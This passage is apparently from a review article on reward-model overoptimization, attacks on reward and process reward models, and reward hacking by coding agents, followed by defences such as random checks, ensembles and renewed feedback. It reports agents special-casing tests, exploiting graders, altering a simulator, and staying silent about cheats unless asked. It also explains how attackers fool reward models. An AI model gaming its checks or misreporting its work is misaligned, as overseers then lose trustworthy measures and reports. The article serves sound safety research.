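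Not every flawed proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true value, so it scores every answer wrongly but still ranks them perfectly. The paper also summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on best-of-N and similar methods. In that work, true value can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors.

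### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, starting from a theorem.

In their model, each possible answer has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability *p*. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the values or the prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the values. The gain is the expected true value of the chosen answer minus μ. The theorem is that

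gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2*p*M))).

The proof derives one limit from the optimization pressure and another from the data.

For the first, note that the base policy's choice is unrelated to true value. The value *R* of the answer it picks is therefore just a normal draw, and the average of e^(*t*(*R* − μ)) is at most e^(*t*²σ²/2) for any positive *t*. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity *f* under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^*f* under the base policy. Taking *f* = *t*(*R* − μ) gives

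*t* × gain ≤ K + *t*²σ²/2.

Dividing by *t* and choosing *t* = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data reveal nothing about any other answer, whose expected value is still μ. So the policy can do no better than to pick the best relevant answer among those in the comparisons. Let Z be that answer's lead over μ, or zero if there is no lead. Since e^(*t*Z) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(*t*(*R* − μ)) over the relevant answers, of which there are at most 2*p*M on average, its average is at most

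(1 + 2*p*M) e^(*t*²σ²/2).

The average of e^(*t*Z) is also at least e raised to *t* times the average of Z. Taking logarithms and choosing the best *t* again gives an upper bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2*p*M)) on the average of Z.

Neither step depends on how the designer fits the proxy or on whether the labels are accurate. Noisy labels don't change the ceiling, though they may make it harder to reach.

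The maximum gain grows very slowly with more data. If every answer is relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and doubling that would take about eight trillion comparisons. Based on the theorem, Aouad and colleagues advise setting the optimization pressure K to about log(*p*M), because less pressure wastes data and more risks optimizing the proxy's errors. For best-of-N, this makes the right N roughly proportional to the number of comparisons. But *p* is a stylized measure of how far comparisons generalize from one prompt to another, and nobody has measured it for a real reward model.

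### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed model with 4 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter gold model compared 300 pairs of answers per prompt, 300,000 in total. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, which covered two prompts, to all 300,000.

They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, tried many values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. The law predicts that this peak grows in proportion to the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form *a* + *b*√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training sets, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for one in M.

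The results rule out fast growth, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which explained 99.0%. Over this range of M, the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise when matched at both ends. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant.

The law also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 answers to approximate the optimum of training with a KL penalty.

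The fit supports the shape of the law more than the explanation behind it. In the theorem, data helps only with answers that appeared in a comparison, but the proxies in the experiment never saw the test prompts, so they must have learned something general about good answers. The gold scores were also not normally distributed, and were skewed towards bad answers on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

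Recording only the peak gold score also leaves out how the score changed beyond each proxy's best N. Finding that N required the gold model.

### A third of the labels flipped

In another run, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the gold model's less preferred answer won in 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The law still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation for the two smaller proxies, though log M did slightly better for the smallest.

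The pattern therefore held even with random errors in a third of the labels, just as a good error-correcting code can recover a message after random flips in a third of its bits. These errors were less harmful than independent flips, because the Bradley–Terry formula flips a label most often when the two answers are nearly equal in value, and a wrong label does the least harm there.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimization resembles choosing among independent normal values using noisy preferences, a model that includes no adversary. Their proof includes a simple way to get close to the ceiling, which also shows how much would change if an adversary chose which labels to flip. The designer picks a set of answers, compares every pair once, and ranks the answers by their number of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the designer can rank 774 answers, all assumed to be relevant to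 one prompt.

If every label flips independently with probability 33.6%, an answer's rank typically shifts up or down by about 40 places. The answer with the most wins will usually be one of the best 40, with a value about two standard deviations above average. An opponent could instead flip only the 773 labels that count against the worst answer, which are 0.26% of all labels. That answer would then win every comparison and rank first, although its value is more than three standard deviations below average.

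The theorem's upper bound would still hold, because flipping labels can't add information about answers that nobody compared. But the designer could no longer count on getting close to it.

The errors in these experiments thus behaved much like random noise, though the conditions were fairly narrow. The gold model was more consistent than people are. The search only picked among answers that a fixed model had written, and it applied no more than about 8 nats of optimization pressure. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

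### Training a policy to find the errors

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary optimization with a deliberate search for errors. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained two proxies that differed only in the order of their training data. One policy maximized the first proxy's score for three times the training length that gave the best results. The other policy, an attacker, earned a reward for answers that the first proxy scored above the usual level and the second proxy scored very low.

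For each of 128 test prompts, the attacker found a case where the first proxy preferred the worse of two answers. The ordinary policy did so for 7.6% of the prompts. Under a stricter definition, which required an above-average proxy score and a gold score near the bottom of the usual range, the rates were 100% for the attacker and 1.3% for the ordinary policy. Many of the ordinary policy's answers were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting.

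The attacker worked because it had information from a second proxy that the ordinary policy lacked. A high score is likely to be wrong when the second proxy strongly disagrees with it. The attacker's strict success rate on the training prompts fell from 93% to 16% when Bukharin and colleagues gave the two proxies equal weight in its reward. The damage depended heavily on the attacker's information, as it does on a channel with an adversary.

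A further experiment repeated the comparison on three reward models near the top of a public benchmark. People who didn't know which method had produced which answer judged 50 examples per method.

| Reward model | Ordinary optimization fooled it | Attacker fooled it | Weakness the attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | Nonsense in the middle of a long text |
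| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | Answers without punctuation |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the AI judge Llama 405B agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in only 24% of cases, while people agreed in 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's answers fool AI judges as well as reward models.

A policy can also find large errors from the score alone, if it searches the kind of text where they occur. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write answers, but used a fixed table to replace every token (a word or piece of a word) with another before the reward model scored the text. The reward model therefore always received nonsense, and the policy learned by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, which nonsense scored highest.

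The table gives average scores on 100 prompts for two reward models, one of which had ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. The two kinds of searched nonsense used different replacement tables.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Searched nonsense, first kind | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Searched nonsense, second kind | 43.8 | 14.8 |

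Random nonsense almost never outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. On the Llama-based reward model, all 800 samples of the second kind of searched nonsense outscored it, so testing only random strings would have suggested that this model handles nonsense well. The high scores were also sensitive to length. Cutting the first kind of searched nonsense from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 reduced its score from above 30 to about 7.

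The search for high-scoring strings in *Catastrophic Goodhart* found only a small gain on an older reward model, and this result shows how much more a thorough search can find. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because Zhang and colleagues removed every good answer from the search, so any high score had to be an error. A policy that starts from ordinary text and is trained with a KL penalty has good answers within reach, and it would have to move far from its starting distribution to produce this nonsense. Anyone who read the output would also notice the problem at once.

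Failures are harder to notice when the output still reads well. Wahi describes a system that used an AI judge to revise its own prompt. After a revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge passed 80% of the system's explanations, up from 23%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

### Reward models that grade each step

Process reward models score every step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to search for weaknesses in three of these models. They first added up to 100 tokens to flawed solutions of competition mathematics problems, using the reward model's gradients to choose the tokens that raised the score most.

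The results varied greatly by model. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score for flawed solutions rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens also raised scores on problems the search had not used. For a model from the same family with 7 billion parameters, the average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. For a third model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search failed, and the average fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

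In the second method, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy to maximize the process reward. It reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems, and about 43% of the gain in reward came from style. The setting probably made hacking more likely, since a policy with 1.5 billion parameters has little chance of solving such problems. Even so, the Qwen model's resistance to the search with gradients didn't carry over to this method. It failed in a different way, by rewarding very short solutions that had no mistakes because they had almost no content.

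How a system combines step scores also matters. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started from correct solutions to school mathematics problems and looked for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the score. Against the same Qwen model, padding the solution with plausible extra steps worked 44 times when the total score was the average step score, and once when it was the lowest step score.

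Most of this follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a solution has four steps with an average score of 0.6, and an edit adds four empty "checks" that score 0.9 each. The average rises to 0.75, but the lowest score can't rise because the weakest step is still there. An edit that rewrites the weakest step can still raise the lowest score, so taking the minimum doesn't protect against all edits.

Shihab and Afrin sorted their edits into 25 categories, by type and size, and kept the most damaging edit in each. They proved that repairing the problems in a large share of categories does not guarantee that the worst remaining problem is small, because the worst problem may be in a category not yet repaired. In a simulation with 576 categories, repairing 96% of them left a problem 62% as severe as the worst original one.

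Shihab and Afrin also proved a conditional guarantee. Suppose every possible attack lies within distance *r* of one that testers have checked, and the damage changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then no attack can exceed the damage of the worst one checked by more than L × *r*. To use this, a tester would need a measure of distance between pieces of reasoning and a way to show that the checked examples come close to everything an optimizer might write. They acknowledge that their 25 categories do not meet these requirements for natural language.

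## Do AI agents that understand their scoring behave like informed adversaries?

The policies in the reward-model experiments learned only from a score. A coding agent, a language model that can read files and run programs, can often also read the task description, the tests that will judge its code, and sometimes the scoring program itself. If a test contradicts the description, a capable agent can detect the contradiction and infer that a high score would be an error.

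An adversary who knows more about a transmission can lower the channel's capacity without making more errors. But an AI agent that knows about a flaw in its scoring can also report it or ignore it. How closely the agent resembles an informed adversary depends on how often it exploits the flaws it notices and what it is trying to achieve when it does.

### Stumbling on a flaw and working one out

Agents learn much of their coding skill through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program scores. If an attempt earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, training reinforces it as readily as it reinforces a good solution. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that worked only for the cases in the tests. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), in 2025 Anthropic attributed this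 behaviour at least partly to training that had rewarded it.

An agent can also find a flaw by reasoning about how the scoring works, which matters most when the flaw is hard to hit by accident. Suppose that random attempts exploit a flaw once in 100,000 tries. A training run with 1,000 attempts at the task has a 1% chance of finding it, but an agent that reads the scoring program might find it on the first attempt. The limits on best-of-N and quantilizers still hold for such an agent, but they are multiples of the rate at which the agent makes bad choices before any further optimization, and that rate may already be high.

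The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which may have made flaws easier to find and made the model more likely to think of exploiting them. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and that the software around the model differed.

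### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

It can be hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that no correct solution can pass. In a "one-off" task, one test requires a wrong value, for example that a prime-checking function rejects 7. In a "conflicting" task, two tests require different results for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so it can pass only by cheating.

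OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to large software projects, and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9%. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest.

The SWE-bench figures are less certain than they look. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken their test files.

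In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three newer Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of the one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5.6% and Haiku 5.5 passed 3.3%. None passed a conflicting task, which a simple exception in the code cannot satisfy. Every cheat was a special rule that made the code fit the altered test, and no agent edited the tests.

Ghosh also found that 16 of the 55 cheats came before the agent had run a single test, and that the typical cheat came on the agent's fourth turn. Agents that cheated had not gone through longer runs of failed tests than agents that didn't. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the agents read the tests, saw the contradiction and wrote code to match the tests, rather than finding the special rule by trial and error.

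Selection amplifies such cheating, as it does any rare error. If Opus 5.5 were equally likely to cheat on every one-off task, someone who ran twelve attempts and kept any that passed would end up with a cheating solution about half the time.

### When an honest solution exists

Impossible tasks show what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, a situation that may be rare in ordinary use. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. Individual models used shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Every model used them more often in harder versions of the tasks, where the shortcuts were the same but an honest solution took about twice as many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never used shortcuts on the standard versions, did so in 1.8% and 1.2%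 of cases on the harder ones.

Rates also jumped at the fifth step of a chain of tasks, the first step scored against data the agent could not see. Thaman interprets this to mean that shortcuts become more tempting when an agent can no longer check its own work. The samples were small, so minor differences between models mean little.

The table lists the rates from these tests to show their range. It does not rank the models, because the tasks, instructions and software differ.

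| Test | Is an honest pass possible? | Model | Share of cases with a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Yes | o3 | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench | Yes | o3 | About 30% |
| Thaman, standard tasks | Yes | 13 models | 0% to 13.9% |
| Thaman, harder tasks | Yes | 13 models | 1.2% to 22.3% |
| One-off LiveCodeBench | No | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| One-off LiveCodeBench | No | Opus 5.5 | 5.6% |
| One-off LiveCodeBench | No | Sonnet 5.5 | 43% |
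| One-off SWE-bench | No | GPT-5 | 76% |

These rates are a better guide to how often models plot against their graders than individual transcripts, because researchers and journalists publish the most striking cases. But the rates come mostly from tasks that researchers built to tempt a model, which can make them too high. They can also be too low, because researchers count only the cheats they detect. When METR compared its two ways of finding cheats in one set of runs, each missed cases that the other caught.

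### A measurement that depends on how one treats cheating

Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. It gives the model more than a hundred coding tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to a day. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, that length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

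METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard software. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how the runs with detected cheating are treated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
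| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reliable |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of about 24, although they come from the same runs. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its usual method, which counts cheating as failure, puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly.

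METR wrote the post under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review it, and says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also notes that instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Does cheating rise with capability?

Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to escalate as models become more capable and optimization gets stronger. They describe four levels of exploitation, in which a policy may exaggerate surface features such as length, fake the reasoning behind an answer, exploit a judge's biases, or alter the tests and tools that produce the score. The last two require some understanding of how scoring works, which weak models lack.

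The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench tasks, but among Anthropic's models the newer and more capable ones cheated less. In Ghosh's tests, the mid-sized Sonnet cheated far more than the stronger Opus or the weaker Haiku. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming projects, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but some of it may be incompetence, since a weak programmer can also write parts that work separately and fail together.

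The kind of training seems to affect exploitation more than capability alone does. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, where the second model in each pair was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning. Across eight settings, five of which did not involve coding, this training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because developers had trained the models on coding tasks. Some of the increase may reflect ability, since several of the earlier models were too weak to reach a point where they could cheat.

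Thaman found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. V3, which learned mainly from examples of good answers, cheated in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Recent Claude models other than Sonnet 5.5 had low rates, which shows that a highly capable model can seldom cheat.

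### Aiming at the grader or following a habit

An agent might cheat because it works out what the grader will reward, or because cheating has become a habit. Both kinds of agent may get the same score on the same task. But if the grader changes, an agent that works out what the grader rewards will change its behaviour too, while one that cheats out of habit will keep cheating in the same way.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this difference as a test. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Neither set described how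 AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers did this with snapshots from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities. For a late snapshot, the copy that had read that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. It also grew on average for trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The influence of users relative to company leaders changed comparatively little.

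This is the best evidence that an agent can aim at its scoring rather than only repeat what worked before. However, the snapshots had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Nearly all the tests involved coding, and the invented documents may have favoured one side without the researchers noticing.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic has reported similar signs inside its models. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered the model's training reward, which suggests that the model had been using that representation.

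Other evidence suggests that agents cheat out of habit. METR's evaluations give a model no reward, so any cheating there must carry over from training. In many runs of one task, o3 tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available, which looks more like a learned routine than a correct analysis of the scoring. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every model they tested exploited flaws more with high reasoning effort than with low, though the difference was often within the margin of error. But the two Claude models cheated as much or more with reasoning turned off, so cheating probably doesn't come only from deliberate reasoning. Habit and deliberate reasoning probably each explain some cases.

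Trying to satisfy the grader can also produce good behaviour. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of groups of coding agents, describes an agent that had no time left to do a job. It reasoned that the situation was probably a test of whether it would admit this, and answered honestly. It might not have done so if it had guessed differently about the grader.

### Where the comparison with an adversary fails

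Some agents have an informed adversary's knowledge. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the task was presented as helping scientists with real-world research.

Newer models were easier to deter. Ghosh added a single sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions and repeated the 60 one-off tasks. Cheats fell from 22 to 8 when the sentence said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and to 6 when it said only that the session was recorded. A plain instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced them to 1. An adversary intent on defeating the user would not stop because it was asked to. Zhong and colleagues found that letting GPT-5 flag a faulty task for a person reduced its cheating on conflicting SWE-bench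 tasks from 54% to 9%.

When asked for a final report, the agents in Ghosh's tests disclosed all 55 of their cheats. When they weren't asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of theirs, mostly because they wrote nothing before submitting. Their silence would give a user the wrong idea of the code, but an agent determined to hide what it did would behave differently. Thaman found that 72% of cheating episodes with visible reasoning included an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical.

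In all these cases, the agents aimed to complete a task or appear to complete it. In a June progress report, METR (2026) reached a similar view of agents inside AI companies. These agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. In August, METR (2026) reported that agents involved in a July incident seemed to be driven mainly by interest in how an evaluation's scorer worked.

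An optimizer that knows what an informed adversary knows but doesn't share its aim can still do as much damage when a flaw in the specification lies close to a harmful action. It is easier to catch than an adversary if it doesn't try to hide. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had been able to detect and report the misbehavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would want to know whether training had removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it, which METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot determine.

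## Which defences against chosen errors carry over to specifications?

A model that can recognize an evaluation, or work out what will satisfy a grader, has some of the advantages of an opponent who knows the code and sees the transmission. Coding theorists have four ways to recover the communication rate lost to such an opponent. The sender and receiver can share a secret, the receiver can accept a short list of possible messages, the sender can see what arrives, or the designer can assume that the opponent's power is limited. AI developers use counterparts of all four, but the conditions that make them work are harder to guarantee for a specification than for a channel.

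| On a channel | With a specification | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Shared secret randomness | Hidden or random checks | The optimizer can't learn what the checks will accept |
| List decoding | Several proxies, with each option scored by the lowest | At least one proxy doesn't overrate the option |
| Feedback | New human judgements during optimization | People notice errors, and their corrections carry over to similar cases |
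| Limits on the opponent | Limits on optimization pressure | A weak search can find good enough options |

### Checks that the optimizer cannot predict

Secretly shuffling a codeword makes an opponent's chosen flips land in random places. Reviewers can do something similar by reading a random sample of an agent's work. Suppose an agent cheats on 10 of its 1,000 tasks and reviewers have time to read 100. If the agent knows which 100, it can cheat on the others and the reviewers will find nothing. If the reviewers pick at random, they will find at least one cheat about 65% of the time. If the agent cheats only once, they will find it 10% of the time, so random checks are much better at detecting repeated cheating than at catching a rare, disastrous cheat.

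The reviewers can draw the sample after the agent has finished, so they don't have to guard a list of tasks. They still have to protect their standard of judgement, because if every reviewer is too easily convinced by confident answers, an agent can do well in any sample by answering every task confidently.

Held-out tests hide the criteria for passing as well as which cases will be checked. Zhao and colleagues used them to expose weaknesses that the visible tests had missed. Announcing a check can also help, as Ghosh found when warning an agent that an AI reviewer would read the transcript.

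### How a hidden check wears out

A hidden check leaks information whenever developers act on its result. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that a tool used only for checking gives the main system no training signal, but it still exerts some optimization pressure if developers use it to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. The essay predicts that developers will do this, because a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model that fails one check and will probably adjust the training and try again.

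The essay gives an example from the board game Go. Its team trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. Without further training, that program beat two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, only about 3% of the time. But a Go player on the team adapted the program's strategy after a few games of trial and error and then won frequently against Leela Zero.

The million plans show how much repeated attempts matter. Suppose a checker catches 99% of plans with wrong scores. If the developers check only the top plan, a wrong one gets past them 1% of the time. If they work down the list until a plan passes, about 1,000 wrong plans come before the first correct one. The checker would miss about ten of these, so the developers will almost certainly accept a wrong plan, after about a hundred rejections on average.

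A short calculation limits the damage to a hidden test's accuracy. Suppose the test has *n* cases, each passed or failed, and the developers learn only whether a system reached the pass mark. After *k* verdicts there are at most 2^*k* possible histories, and so at most 2^*k* systems that the developers could have ended up with. For any one of them, the chance that its average on the test exceeds its true average by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that this happens to any of them is therefore at most

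2^*k* × e^(−2*nt*²).

With 10,000 test cases, one can be 95% confident that a system the developers have never tested before scores at most 1.2 percentage points too high. The margin grows to 2.2 points after the developers have seen ten yes-or-no verdicts, and to 19 after a thousand. If they see the exact number of passes instead, each result can carry about 13 bits of information, so 75 results can widen the margin as much as a thousand verdicts.

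This is a worst-case bound, and developers who are not trying to game their own test will usually do much less harm. It also covers only averages over cases like those in the test, so it does not help with an error that affects one option in a million.

The FAR AI essay recommends preventing the main system from querying any checking tool that training doesn't need, and keeping that tool's results out of training. Developers can also limit the number of verdicts a tool gives and replace its test cases. Some information about the checks will inevitably leak, because a check is useful only if someone acts on its results.

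### Several proxies, and the most pessimistic score

With list decoding, the receiver may not know which message is right but can be sure it is on the list. The counterpart for specifications is to keep several proxies and score each option by the lowest score any of them gives it. If every option has at least one proxy that doesn't overrate it, the lowest score never exceeds the true value, so the option the optimizer picks is worth at least as much as its score.

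Suppose several proxies score the million plans, each with its own random errors in 1% of scores. A wrong plan beats every correct one only if all the proxies give it a wrong score above 0.9. The chance of that is one in a thousand for one proxy, one in a million for two and one in a billion for three. The table also shows the effect of the proxies sharing 1% of their errors, meaning that they all give the same wrong scores to the same 100 plans.

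| Number of proxies | Chance that the top plan is wrong, separate errors | Chance that the top plan is wrong, 1% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |

About ten of the 100 shared errors are scores above 0.9, and adding more proxies with the same errors will not remove them. A set of reward models is not guaranteed to include one that is right about a given answer.

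In experiments, ensembles of reward models have reduced overoptimization but not always prevented it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used Gao and colleagues' design and flipped 25% of the training labels. They trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-N, this practically eliminated the fall in the gold score. With reinforcement learning, it reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the fall without reducing performance.

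Using five models trained with different seeds probably works well against random label errors, because the models can fit the same noise in different ways. But a bias that most labellers share would pull all five in the same direction.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models which did about equally well on ordinary data could give very different scores once a policy had been optimized against one of them. Ensembles helped, and helped more when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some reward hacking remained in every case because all the members made similar errors.

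The FAR AI essay anticipated this problem. Inputs that fool one model often fool others, and a system can combine tricks aimed at several models. The essay therefore recommends helpers of different kinds, such as one that searches for inputs on which the main system misbehaves and another that examines the system's internal workings. Developers would treat an alarm from any one helper as a warning. This is a stronger version of the lowest-score rule because the helpers have less in common.

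Developers can also use disagreement between proxies to decide where to look for errors. Bukharin and colleagues added the answers their attacker found to the training data, which made the reward models more robust and reinforcement learning more stable.

Pessimism can also help with a single proxy if the developers know how uncertain each score is. Arbital's agent usually picked a bad action because its estimates for the bad actions were far less reliable than those for the good ones. If it subtracted two standard deviations from each estimate before choosing, it would pick a bad action about 5% of the time and gain about $8 on average. But if it wrongly believed that just one of the bad estimates was as reliable as the good ones, it would pick a bad action about 40% of the time. An ensemble whose members all make the same mistake produces this kind of false confidence, because their agreement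 makes the score seem reliable.

Pessimism steers the system away from anything unfamiliar, including excellent options that the proxies have little data about. On a channel, the sender and receiver can use a short shared key to narrow a list of possible messages to one. A designer could similarly ask people to choose between the candidate objectives, and in principle about seven yes-or-no answers would pick one out of a hundred. The answers help only if one of the hundred is right and people can tell which.

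### Asking people again

Feedback helps even against an opponent who sees everything, because the sender can respond to errors as they happen. A policy trained against a fixed reward model gets no such feedback. Marklund and colleagues note that their theorem about how many bits a safe objective needs applies to objectives that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that continuing to learn people's preferences could reduce the number of bits needed in advance. The designer could comment on the agent's actions, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what the designer wants. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

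In their example, a coding agent for an energy grid is rewarded for keeping outages rare and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually fix a particular failure like this by changing the reward once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

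How well renewed feedback works depends on how far each correction generalizes. About 1,000 of the million plans have wrong scores that beat every correct one. If people keep correcting the top plan's score and each correction affects only that plan, they need about 1,000 corrections before the top plan is right. If each correction also fixes a tenth of the remaining errors, they need about 66. Text has so many possible answers that correcting errors one at a time would be hopeless.

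Alignment researchers disagree about what this means for reward models. Optimists argue that a reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current policy might soon produce, and that developers can collect new labels as the policy changes. On this view, using a reward model that is easy to fool mainly means that training needs more labels, and larger models have tended to need fewer. Sceptics reply that the number of labels could become enormous if people have to correct most exploits individually, and that developers want to collect as few as they can. The risk is greatest when a policy has to learn something beyond human ability, since this may take much more optimization than bringing out a skill that the base model already has.

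The FAR AI essay accepts that an overseer (a model that scores the main system's behaviour) can recover from exploitation if people see through the exploit and correct it in time. But the system may find exploits faster than people can respond, or learn to fool the people too, as did one system that learned in training to appear to grasp an object without doing so. Human feedback reflects only what people believe happened, unlike feedback on a communication channel, which shows the sender exactly what the receiver got.

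One of the essay's proposals is to return the main system to a checkpoint, a copy saved before it learned an exploit, and retrain it with the corrected overseer. The overseer then doesn't have to catch every new exploit the first time, as long as it doesn't keep missing the same one. The developers can also compare the systems trained with the old and new overseers, and a large difference may reveal an exploit they had missed. The method requires extra training and still relies on people eventually recognizing the exploit.

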